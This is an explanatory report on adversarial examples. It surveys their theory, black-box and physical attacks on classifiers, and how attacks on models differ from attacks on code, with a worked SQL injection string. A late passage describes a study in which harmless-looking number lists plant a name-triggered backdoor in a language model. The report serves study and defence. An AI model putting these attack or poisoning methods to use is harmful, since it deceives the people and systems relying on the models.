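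Transfer also fits the linear explanation better. If adversarial examples lie along broad directions, two models with similar weights will share many of them, which would not be expected if the examples were isolated points specific to one model. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by creating adversarial examples on a maxout network. When a linear classifier also got one of these wrong, it gave the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%. The researchers acknowledged that linearity did not explain all the shared mistakes.

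"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) also ruled out some simpler explanations. Averaging several models should remove errors caused by the quirks of individual models, but a group of twelve networks still had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole group. A model trained to represent the digits themselves as well as their labels had an error rate of 97.5%. A radial basis function (RBF) network got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test digits. It did not generalise well enough to replace ordinary networks, and attempts to train deeper versions failed.

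The figure of 5.9 assumes that the average weight stays at 0.01 however many inputs there are. If training on larger images produces smaller weights, the attacker gains less from the extra pixels. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested the effect of image size by comparing the same kinds of images at different resolutions. In one dataset, going from 64 to 400 pixels per side increased the number of pixels 39-fold. The average squared change needed to cause a mistake fell about 15-fold, so the typical change per pixel fell about 4-fold. Larger images did make attacks easier, but by much less than the 39-fold drop in change per pixel that the linear calculation would predict with fixed weights.

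The linear argument also doesn't explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the weights reflect real patterns in the data. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, meaning that it correlates with the correct label. It is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, including subtle patterns that people can't see and an attacker can easily reverse.

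To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph slightly until a standard model gave it a randomly chosen label, then relabelled the photograph to match. To a person, most of the dataset appeared mislabelled, since a picture that still looked like a dog might now carry the label "cat". A new model trained only on these images nevertheless achieved good accuracy on unaltered test photographs. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify real cats, because the second model would have learned nothing useful from meaningless quirks of the first.

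In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training images to retain mainly the features used by a model already trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust model. This suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the data, not only from the network's design. It also offers another explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models, since models trained on similar data will pick up the same fragile patterns.

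Ilyas and colleagues did not argue that all adversarial examples arise this way. They cited examples constructed by another researcher, Nakkiran, that did not use such features and from which a new model could learn nothing general. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) similarly distinguishes examples that manipulate fragile features from "adversarial bugs" that do not. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that a model can learn good general-purpose representations from the fragile patterns alone, as it should be able to if they were as useful as ordinary image features.

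Another explanation is based on how networks store what they learn. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, an image classifier that distinguishes 1,000 classes using an internal list of 512 numbers. The directions representing the features can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly affects the readings of others.

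On an ordinary image, few features are active and the interference stays small. Suppose 100 features each add 0.05 to the reading for "cat" when active. If three are active, they add 0.15. An attacker who activates all 100 adds 5. Small effects accumulate as in the linear argument, but among the network's internal features as well as among pixels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, and argues that it explains why the changes look like noise.

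Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked instead at the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network gave the chosen class a probability above 90%, and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For small colour images with 3,072 inputs, a standard network's set varied in about 3,060 directions. Real photographs of a single class varied in only about 10 to 20, depending on the measurement method. A region that extends in almost every direction will pass close to nearly any image, so an attacker can give nearly any image the label "cat" with a small change.

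Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attacks better. This is a correlation, and the argument that high dimension causes the weakness relies on a simplified geometric model. The finding also doesn't rule out linearity as a cause, because a linear classifier divides the input space with a flat boundary, and the region on each side extends in every direction.

The linear argument has held up as an explanation of how many tiny changes can have a large effect, and the success of the fast gradient sign method supports it. The stronger claim that linearity is the primary cause has held up less well. The data affect which directions are vulnerable, and interference inside the network probably contributes. How much each factor matters is unsettled, and the 2026 study of image size does not settle whether the main cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real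 data or the networks themselves.

### Who was first

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that the field began with Szegedy's group. The spam-filter research of 2004 came before the Szegedy paper, and so did Biggio and Roli's own gradient attack on neural networks.

Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, largely agrees about the order of publication. He describes the two discoveries as concurrent and notes that Biggio's paper came out earlier in 2013, while Szegedy's appeared late that year. His earliest written record of Szegedy's work is an email from 2012, so the research began well before publication. A timeline in slides by Goodfellow (2017) starts with the spam-filter game of 2004 and places Biggio's attack before Szegedy's.

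Goodfellow credits Szegedy's group with first observing transfer, but Biggio and Roli claim the first demonstration for their surrogate experiment, at least for models of the same type trained on different data. Their claim is sound within that limit. Szegedy's group went further by showing transfer between networks of different designs, and between networks trained on entirely separate images, without using the target's answers.

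Biggio and Roli also say that their 2013 paper contained the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against nonlinear models. But the paper's digit experiment, which altered a 3 until the classifier labeled it a 7, used a linear SVM. The nonlinear models in the paper were the PDF detectors.

Other researchers had already attacked learned models and published a gradient attack on a neural network, but Szegedy's group was the first to show that almost invisible changes could reliably mislead the best image classifiers of the time. The result was striking partly because, as Goodfellow points out, researchers had only recently stopped expecting such models to fail.

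## From a puzzle about neural networks to a security research area, 2015 to 2018

The attack on the panda picture required a copy of the network and a way to feed it numbers more precise than an ordinary image file can hold, and real attackers would often have neither. Starting in 2016, researchers tested whether adversarial examples still worked when the attacker could only send inputs to a remote model and see its outputs, or could only change objects in front of a camera.

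### Attacking a model through its answers

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked classifiers running on other companies' servers. They assumed an attacker who sees only the predicted label for each input, not the probabilities, and knows nothing about the model's design or training data. Biggio's group had already trained a surrogate model on a target's outputs, using 100 real files. The new attack also started from a small set of realistic inputs but then generated thousands more.

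Suppose the target reads handwritten digits. The attacker writes ten examples of each digit, sends them to the target, and trains a substitute network on the labels that come back. The attacker then makes a new input from each old one:

new x = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_c(x))

Here c is the label that the target gave to x, F_c(x) is the probability that the substitute gives to that label, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. The step follows the direction in which the substitute's output is most sensitive, because the attacker most needs to know how the target behaves there. The attacker sends the new inputs to the target for labeling, adds the labeled inputs to the training set, retrains the substitute, and repeats. Querying the target with random noise instead did not work, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit.

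Each round doubles the training set, so 100 digits become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker then uses the fast gradient sign method to find adversarial examples for the substitute and sends them to the target, hoping they transfer.

The first target was a classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks automatically on its customers' data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and 36 hours later had access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy whose design they could not see. Starting from 150 other MNIST images, their attack made the classifier misclassify 84.24% of the altered digits. When they started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad instead, it misclassified 78.72%.

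The substitute trained from the trackpad digits got only 67% of ordinary test digits right, but it just had to make roughly the same distinctions as the target in the places that mattered for the attack.

Papernot and colleagues repeated the experiment on services run by Amazon and Google. They tried two kinds of substitute, a neural network and logistic regression, which is a linear classifier that converts its scores into probabilities. The Amazon and Google models each misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits. The table shows their error rates on altered digits.

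| Queries to train the substitute | Substitute | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Neural network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | Neural network | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| 2,000 | Logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | Neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| 6,400 | Logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |

The runs with 2,000 queries doubled the training set for three rounds, then added only 400 inputs in each of the next three. They also reversed the direction of the step from time to time. Together, these changes cut the number of queries by more than two-thirds and made the attack only slightly less effective.

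The attack showed that keeping a model's parameters secret does not protect it. But the researchers had trained all three targets themselves, using their own accounts and a standard dataset, so the experiment did not show that anyone could fool a product in use. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) contrasts the Google service in this experiment with Google's Cloud Vision, which the company trained on its own large dataset.

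The changes were also large, up to 0.3 per pixel. In a test on a local network, changes of 0.25 transferred only 22% of the time, compared with 85% for changes of 0.5.

### Transfer between different kinds of model

Amazon's documentation indicated that its classifier used logistic regression, yet a neural network had worked well as a substitute. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow tested such combinations systematically in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). They trained five kinds of model on MNIST: neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees, and nearest neighbours (which gives an input the label of the most similar training examples).

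They first compared models of the same kind trained on different data. Adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models more than 94% of the time, and between neural networks at least 49% of the time. They often transferred just as well between different kinds of models. Digits altered to fool logistic regression also fooled a support vector machine 91% of the time and a decision tree 87% of the time.

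Decision trees were the most vulnerable to examples made for other models, with error rates from 47% to 89%. Neural networks were the least vulnerable, at 1% to 38%. The low end of these ranges is hard to interpret because the changes calculated for decision trees were only about a tenth as large as those for the other models. When all five models voted, the majority was still wrong up to 44% of the time.

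Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, studied large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, rather than simple images of handwritten digits with only ten possible labels. They chose 100 photographs that five networks all classified correctly. When they altered the photographs to make one network give any wrong label, each of the others classified at most 39% correctly. But when they altered the photographs to make one network give a particular wrong label, a second network gave that label at most 4% of the time.

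Liu and colleagues reasoned that a change that fools several networks at once is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them. They therefore searched for an image x* that minimises

−log[Σ αᵢ pᵢ(y* | x*)] + λ d(x, x*)

where pᵢ(y* | x*) is the probability that network i gives to the chosen label y*, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and d measures how far x* is from the original photograph x. They used four of the networks in the search and kept the fifth for testing. The fifth now gave the chosen label between 11% and 46% of the time, depending on which network it was. The typical change per pixel had also grown, from about 23 to about 30 brightness levels out of 255, but enlarging the changes made on a single network had not helped.

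They then sent the altered photographs to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service that had trained its own model on data they knew nothing about. They did not query it while designing the attack. Of 100 images made with four networks, 76 received labels unrelated to the real content and 18 received labels close to the chosen one. For a picture of a rose hip, the chosen label was "stupa", a Buddhist monument, and Clarifai labelled the altered version "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". With images made on a single network, 57 received unrelated labels and 2 received labels close to the chosen one.

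Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's, so the researchers had to judge for themselves which labels were close matches. The Clarifai test was still stronger evidence than the Amazon and Google tests, because Clarifai had built the model for its own customers.

The same paper complicates Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples transfer because networks learn similar weights. If that were so, the networks' gradients should point in similar directions, but Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular. Yet when they plotted how the networks classified variations of one photograph, the boundaries of the correct region nearly coincided, so networks can evidently fail on the same images even when their gradients point in different directions.

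### Printed photographs

These attackers could still send an image file straight to the model. A robot or a car takes its own pictures, so the attacker does not control the lighting, the angle or the noise in the camera. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested whether small changes to an image would still fool a model under such conditions.

They altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, a standard image classifier, and printed the originals and the altered versions on an office printer. They photographed the pages by hand with a phone, and software cropped each picture and gave it to the classifier. Each test used 102 randomly chosen photographs. The table shows the classifier's accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 levels.

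| Attack | Photos of unaltered prints | Altered image files | Photos of altered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step (fast gradient sign method) | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Many small steps away from the correct label | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The attack that worked best on image files was the least effective after the images were printed and photographed. It takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient each time, which produces a finer pattern that is more easily destroyed by printing and photographing. The cruder one-step attack lost almost none of its effectiveness. Kurakin and colleagues had not tried to prepare their images for the camera, so they expected that an attacker who did could do better.

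A later experiment supports that expectation. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) used six images and 113 phone photographs. Ordinary digital attacks, including the one-step method, failed after printing, but attacks that accounted for the printer's distortions often reduced accuracy to zero. How well an attack works without that adjustment seems to depend a good deal on the equipment.

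Kurakin and colleagues knew the classifier's parameters, though they showed that some prints also fooled a phone app that used a different model. They worked indoors with the camera pointing almost straight at the page, and they altered the whole picture, including the background. Someone attacking a road sign cannot alter the sky behind it, and a moving car's camera captures the sign from a different distance in every frame.

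### Eyeglass frames

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, presented at a computer security conference in October 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues confined the changes to a pair of glasses. On a computer, they could fool a face recognition network by changing the pixels of a face by an average of 1.7 levels. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, which would obscure such a small change. Glasses cover only a small part of the face, but they can be brightly coloured without looking unusual, which allows larger changes.

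Their algorithm looked for a pattern that worked on a whole set of photographs of the wearer. It penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture badly, and colours that the printer could not reproduce. Printing a pair of frames cost about 22 cents.

Three of the researchers wore the frames to test two networks they had trained, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. When they aimed only to avoid recognition, the networks misidentified the wearer in 80% to 100% of the photographs. One wearer needed larger frames to fool one of the networks, possibly because he was the only person wearing glasses in its training photographs.

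Impersonating a particular person was harder. Each wearer tried to pass for two randomly chosen people. Two of the six attempts worked in every photograph, two worked in about 88% of photographs, and two worked in only about 16%.

A system controlling a door would normally reject a face unless the network was confident enough. Sharif and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each network that kept false matches rare without rejecting too many legitimate users. Two impersonations still worked every time, but the success rates of the other four fell to 75%, 48%, 0% and 0%.

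In the tests by Sharif and colleagues, the wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, and the attacker knew everything about the network. The researchers acknowledged that they had not measured whether other people would find the glasses suspicious. They also fooled Face++, a commercial face recognition service, with an average of 25 to 134 queries per impersonation, but only by editing image files. The model they fooled covered ten people, and they had trained it themselves through the service.

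Some of the same researchers later reported sturdier and less conspicuous eyeglass frames in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019). But Cohen and Sharif point out in *Accessorize in the Dark* that many access-control systems work in near-infrared light, and that success against ordinary colour cameras did not show how robust those systems were.

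### A turtle and a stop sign

In 2017, other researchers argued that attacks like Kurakin's posed little danger to cars, because the changes stopped working as the camera moved. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, responded by making movement part of the calculation. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, searches for an x′ that maximises

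E[log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, and E is the average over all the transformations the attacker expects. The first term rewards a high probability for the chosen label y*, and the second penalises a visible difference from the original. At each step the algorithm draws a new sample of transformations and follows the average gradient.

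For a solid object, x is the coloured pattern on its surface, and t produces a picture of the object from a random viewpoint. Once the viewpoint and lighting are fixed, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of points on the pattern, plus a constant. The algorithm can therefore calculate how changes to the pattern would change the picture. Athalye and colleagues also included camera noise and the 3D printer's colour errors.

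Inception v3, the classifier in Kurakin's experiment, was tested on a printed turtle designed to be classified as a rifle. In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, it labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times, made some other mistake 16 times, and identified it correctly twice. It labelled a printed baseball, designed to be classified as an espresso, as an espresso in 59 photographs. It identified ordinary prints of both objects correctly.

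This disproved the claim that a changing viewpoint is a defence on its own. The attack still required full knowledge of the classifier and an object made with the attacker's pattern on it. Inception v3 is also a general-purpose image classifier, not part of a car or a security scanner.

Eykholt and colleagues attacked an existing object, the stop sign described at the start of this report. They averaged over real photographs of signs as well as simulated changes. They first let the algorithm alter the whole sign to find where alterations had the most effect, then confined the alterations to sticker-shaped patches in those areas.

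They photographed the stickered sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees, and their classifier classified it as "Speed Limit 45" every time. They then filmed it from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Some successes were narrow. From five feet away at an angle of 45 degrees, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%.

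The experiment differed from real driving mainly because the researchers cropped every picture to the sign by hand. A car has to find the sign first, usually with a detector, a model that locates and names the objects in a scene. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the pictures partly at random, the classifier labeled the sign "Speed Limit 45" less often, 70% of the time on average, but still mislabeled it 90% of the time.

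*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not work on the leading detectors. Eykholt's group replied with a modified attack on YOLO, one of those detectors. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) pointed out that the attacker has to tamper with every object they want misread, and proposed putting a sticker on the camera instead. None of these experiments tested whether a complete vehicle would fail to stop.

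### Security habits

By this time the researchers were borrowing practices from computer security. Papernot's group told MetaMind, Amazon and Google about the attack, as someone who finds a software flaw would tell the vendor. Before reporting any results, the group also stated what its attacker could see and do, which many earlier papers on neural networks had not done.

Papernot, McDaniel, Sinha and Wellman set out a general threat model in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016). They traced data through a system, from the physical world to a sensor, a digital representation, the model and then an action. An attacker could interfere at any of these stages. Someone who puts stickers on a sign acts before the sensor, while someone who edits an image file acts after it. The threat model combined the stage of the attack with the attacker's knowledge and goals,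 extending the taxonomy that Barreno and colleagues had proposed ten years earlier.

Results from different papers were hard to compare because each group wrote its own attack code. A defence could appear to work because the model was robust or because the attack code contained a mistake. In 2016, Goodfellow, Papernot and others released CleverHans, a software library that provided standard versions of the main attacks. They named it after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of people watching. One of the sign classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues attacked used a network design from this library.

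In 2017 Google Brain organised a competition at the machine learning conference NIPS. Some teams submitted programs that altered images to make a classifier give either any wrong answer or a particular one, and others submitted classifiers built to resist them. The organisers ran the attacks against the defences, so attackers had to fool models they had never seen. A team from Tsinghua University won both attack contests with a method that, like Liu's, calculated its changes on several networks at once. The contest was still what Goodfellow calls a toy game, because the rules limited how much each pixel could change.

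In May 2018 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main academic security conferences, hosted the first Deep Learning and Security workshop, where Goodfellow gave the keynote "Defense Against the Dark Arts". Security researchers had been meeting about attacks on learned models for years, and the workshop mainly connected them with deep learning researchers. The organisers of the 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, came from both groups. They included Biggio and Laskov, who had worked on malware detectors before the panda picture existed, and Nicholas Carlini, who had become known for breaking defences of neural networks.

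Carlini also keeps a public list of papers on adversarial examples, which had thousands of entries by the early 2020s. It includes papers that merely use adversarial examples heavily, so it overstates the amount of security research.

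## How attacks on models differ from attacks on code and on networks

In the interview insideHPC published in August 2017, Goodfellow told Andrew Ng, a fellow machine learning researcher, that attackers can fool a learned model even if the program runs the correct code and the source of every message is verified. He called the older problem of wrong code application-level security and the older problem of false senders network-level security.

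These definitions are narrower than usual. Most specialists would also count eavesdropping as a network attack, for example. But the narrower definitions make the claim easy to test on a single email service, by attacking it in all three ways and asking what a code audit and a signature check would reveal each time.

### Three attacks on one email service

Suppose the service lets users search their mail by sender. When Alice searches for messages from Bob, the service sends its database a command in SQL, a common database language:

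`SELECT subject FROM messages WHERE owner = 'alice' AND sender = 'bob'`

The programmer built this command by pasting in whatever the user types. Alice types `x' OR 'a'='a` instead of a name, and the database receives:

`SELECT subject FROM messages WHERE owner = 'alice' AND sender = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`

Alice's first quotation mark ends the sender's name early, so the database reads the rest of her text as part of the command. The command now returns any message that either belongs to Alice and comes from "x", or satisfies 'a'='a'. Because 'a'='a' is always true, Alice sees the subject lines of everybody's mail. This attack, called SQL injection, works because the database executes data as a command.

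A parameterised query prevents it. The service sends the command with a placeholder, `sender = ?`, and sends Alice's text separately. The database works out the command's structure without looking at her text, so nothing she types can change it. The database looks for a sender literally named `x' OR 'a'='a` and finds none.

An auditor reading the service's code would find the faulty line. Checking who sent the request would reveal nothing, because Alice sent it from her own account.

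The next attacker sends Alice a message that appears to come from her bank. The basic mail protocol lets a sender write any address in the "From" line. An auditor would find no mistake in the mail program, because it follows the protocol.

A digital signature exposes the forgery. The bank's mail server reduces each message to a number h, called a hash, and computes a signature s from it with a private number d. Alice's service recomputes h from the message it received and checks the signature with two public numbers, e and n. In RSA, a common signature method, the calculations are essentially

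signing: s = h^d mod n

checking: s^e mod n = h

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. With the toy values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a message with hash 4 has the signature 4^7 mod 33 = 16, and the check gives 16^3 mod 33 = 4. If a forger copies that signature onto a message with hash 5, the numbers don't match. Real values of n have hundreds of digits, which makes it impractical to work out d from the public numbers.

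Alice's service must also confirm that the key belongs to the domain in the "From" line. And the bank has to announce that it signs all its mail, because otherwise a missing signature isn't evidence of forgery.

The last attacker is a spammer who owns a domain and signs every message properly. The service uses the word-weighing filter from the earlier example. The spammer again adds "meeting", "thanks" and "invoice", which lowers the score to 1.4, under the threshold of 1.5, so Alice receives the message.

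The signature is valid because the message came from the domain it names. An auditor can confirm that the program looked up the right weights, added them correctly and compared the total with the threshold. The auditor can also recompute the weights from the training mail, where "meeting" was more common in legitimate messages, and get the same values.

| | SQL injection | Forged sender | Adversarial message |
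|---|---|---|---|
| Where the flaw lies | A line of the service's code | A protocol that doesn't verify senders | Weights learned from training mail |
| Is there a specification to check against? | Yes: user text must not change the command | Yes: the signature must match the domain's key | No, only labelled examples |
| Does one fix close the whole class? | Yes, if programmers use parameterised queries everywhere | Largely, if senders sign and recipients check | No known fix does |
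| Cost of the fix in normal use | Almost none | Some genuine forwarded mail fails the check | Stricter filtering blocks more legitimate mail |
| Does the attack carry over to other systems? | To systems with the same mistake | To systems that don't check senders | Often to separately trained models |

### Rules and examples

The rule that SQL injection breaks can be stated in one sentence, and an auditor can check code against it without having seen an attack. Other code has to meet equally definite rules. In November 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, fixed a flaw that PeRu's *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu* calls a curiosity. PHP sent data unencrypted if the "s" in "https://" was a capital letter. Web standards ignore capitalization in that part of an address, so this was plainly a mistake.

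Developers can't write down a rule that defines spam, and whether a message is unwanted depends partly on who receives it. They instead train a filter on labelled examples, which don't include a spammer's new message.

Ivan Evtimov, who had worked on the stop sign attack, met the same difficulty in products with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe what they learned from attacking deployed systems with full access. They wanted to borrow a standard protection against SQL injection, in which a web application strips dangerous characters from form input before passing it to the database. The equivalent for a self-driving car would be to reject painted, printed or projected pictures of road signs before the sign reader processes them.

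Evtimov and colleagues concluded that for many systems "input validity itself is ill-defined". Even where people can tell valid inputs from invalid ones, developers often lack the data to train a model to do it. Standard image collections don't distinguish a projected sign from a real one. For speech, the benchmark for detecting fake recordings had 18,000 utterances, while a speech recognition dataset had more than 65,000. They also expected any model trained to screen inputs to be vulnerable to adversarial examples too.

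Stripping dangerous characters is the weaker of the two defences against SQL injection, because the programmer has to anticipate all of them. *PHP 30 July 2026 security releases* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists a fix for an injection flaw in PHP's PostgreSQL extension that involved a backslash in a quoted string. A parameterised query needs no list of dangerous characters, since it keeps the command and the data apart. A spam filter has no such separation to enforce, because the words a spammer adds are the kind of data the filter is supposed to weigh.

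### What a repair achieves

Some flaws in code are harder to eliminate than SQL injection. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws known together as PHP2Shell. According to *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026), the flaws involved how PHP handles data in memory when an error interrupts a web request. An attacker could use them to run commands on a server without logging in. Because the flaws were in PHP itself, even a site that only displayed "Hello World" could be vulnerable.

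The faulty code was more than ten years old. Researchers at the security company Wiz said that AI had enabled one person to turn the weaknesses into a working attack in a week, which would previously have taken an excellent team months.

This was a wrong-code attack in Goodfellow's sense. The developers followed the usual pattern of identifying the faulty operations, correcting them and publishing the numbers of the fixed versions. Site owners could then protect themselves against those two flaws by installing one of those versions.

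The protection did not extend to similar flaws. On 19 November the developers fixed 17 more, seven of them critical, so site owners who had updated in October had to update again. One of these flaws got around October's repair, as Bar (2026) explains in *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities*. By default, PHP keeps information about a visitor's session in a file, which it can update while the visitor uploads something. If the process stops partway through, perhaps because it runs out of memory, it can leave a damaged file behind. An attacker who has carefully arranged the file's contents can make PHP create objects of the attacker's choosing when it next loads the file.

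Another of the November flaws resembled SQL injection. PeRu reports that PHP-FPM, a program that runs PHP for web servers, did not discard unread data at the end of a request. An attacker could hide a second request in that data, and PHP would run it as code if the server reused the connection. Programmers have known for decades to keep data and commands apart, but they still sometimes fail to.

The contrast with models is smaller than the SQL example suggests, because knowing how to prevent a type of flaw does not remove it from millions of lines of existing code. But each PHP repair corrected a definite error, and properly written websites did not need the faulty behaviour.

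Repairing the spam filter involves a trade-off. If the service lowers the threshold from 1.5 to 1.3, it blocks this spam but also every legitimate message that scores 1.4. Retraining can produce better weights, but the spammer can look for new words, and the filter can't treat all the words of ordinary business mail as signs of spam. A service that strictly enforces signatures will also reject some genuine mail, because a mailing list can invalidate a message's signature by adding a footer.

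Switching suppliers also protects less against attacks on models than against attacks on code. PHP2Shell affected WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three programs for managing websites, because all three run on PHP, so a site that didn't use PHP was safe from it. But the Clarifai test suggests that a service that switches to another company's model may still be vulnerable to the same adversarial examples.

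Openness also affects models and code differently. Many security experts favour publishing a program's code so that outsiders can find its flaws. Evtimov and colleagues point out that publishing a model's parameters lets attackers compute the gradient, which makes adversarial examples much easier to find. Outsiders can study the model too, but they can't correct a weight as they would a line of code. The developers Evtimov and colleagues worked with preferred to keep their designs secret.

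### Poisoning needs no faulty code

An attacker can also poison a model without altering any software. The training program learns from the examples it receives, as its programmers intended. Checking where the examples came from will expose data from a stranger, but not an attacker's material that a trusted supplier has unknowingly collected from the web.

Inspecting the suspicious examples may not help either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German when asked ordinary questions.

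They then repeated the training with the same 5,000 lists and 100,000 clean ones. The model had written the clean lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. Adding these harmless lists produced a backdoor, and the trained copy now answered in German 72% of the time if a question contained the name Michael, and never if it didn't.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression model. In the 5,000 poisoned lists, the number task and the name always appear together, so training cannot separate their effects and tends to link German with the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the link to German, which leaves the name as the better predictor.

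The same pattern appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits and, more weakly, in experiments where the hidden trait was harmful behaviour. The language models trained for the study were small by 2026 standards, so the size of the effect in the largest models is uncertain. Even so, an auditor who tests each batch of data separately could approve both and miss a backdoor that appears only when a developer combines them.

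### Older attacks on working systems

Attackers were getting past correct code and authentic messages long before they attacked neural networks. In October 2000 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier described "semantic attacks", which exploit the meaning people give to information. His opening example was a hoax from that August, in which somebody sent a news distributor a false press release announcing that the chief executive of Emulex, a technology company, had resigned. The share price fell by about 60% before the hoax was discovered.

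The hoaxer had forged the sender, so a signature might have stopped that attack. But people can also believe a lie from a correctly identified source. Schneier called semantic attacks the third wave, after physical attacks on equipment and attacks on the workings of software and networks. He also warned that false input might do more damage to an automated process than to a person, because a computer cannot look for corroboration as people do. His warning is close to Goodfellow's third category, which came 17 years later.

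Phishing is the most familiar semantic attack. The attacker registers a domain that looks like the bank's, signs the message and asks Alice for her password. The software works, the signature is valid, and Alice makes the mistake. The adversarial message works in nearly the same way, except that it fools the filter instead of Alice.

The main difference between fooling a model and fooling Alice is how the attacker can prepare. An attacker can sometimes copy a model, calculate which change to a message would affect its judgement most, and test 10,000 versions on it without being noticed. Nobody can do any of this with Alice. A message that fools one copy of the model will also fool every identical copy, whereas another customer of the bank may see through the message that fooled Alice.

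In other cases the attacker misleads a program that makes no judgement about meaning. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), described a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler overwrote the records, although the user had no permission to change them.

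Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its special privileges for someone who lacks them. The compiler followed its instructions and nobody had faked an identity. The problem was that it held two sets of permissions, its own and the user's, and had no way to determine which applied to the file.

Correct code and authentic senders therefore don't distinguish attacks on models from older attacks. But the confused deputy problem has a general fix, which is to make users pass a capability that combines the file's name with their permission to use it. A user without access to the billing file has no permission to pass on, so the compiler doesn't need to judge anyone's intentions. Researchers later applied Hardy's term to language-model assistants that obey instructions hidden in the text they read, where permissions are only part of the problem.

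### Are the parameters a faulty program?

One could object that the code in Goodfellow's third category is not correct. A classifier's answers depend much more on its parameters than on the short program that multiplies and adds them. If the parameters count as a program written by the training algorithm, a sign reader that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign is running a faulty program, and adversarial examples would belong to application-level security.

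Whether to call the parameters faulty is partly a dispute about words, and calling them faulty does not make them easier to repair. An auditor can't point to the wrong weight among millions and has no complete description of correct behaviour to compare them with. Goodfellow's distinction is useful mainly for recognising that a flaw can exist where neither the auditor nor the programmer has a rule to apply.

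*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) avoids the dispute by defining a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy. The cause can be a software defect, a design decision or a change in the surroundings. Buildings were not vulnerable to aircraft before aircraft existed. Similarly, the misreading of stickered stop signs became a security problem when developers began putting sign readers in cars.

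An attacker can combine flaws in a model with flaws in the software that runs it. TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, has had memory errors. An attacker who can exploit such an error may be able to corrupt other people's inputs or the model's calculations without designing an adversarial example.

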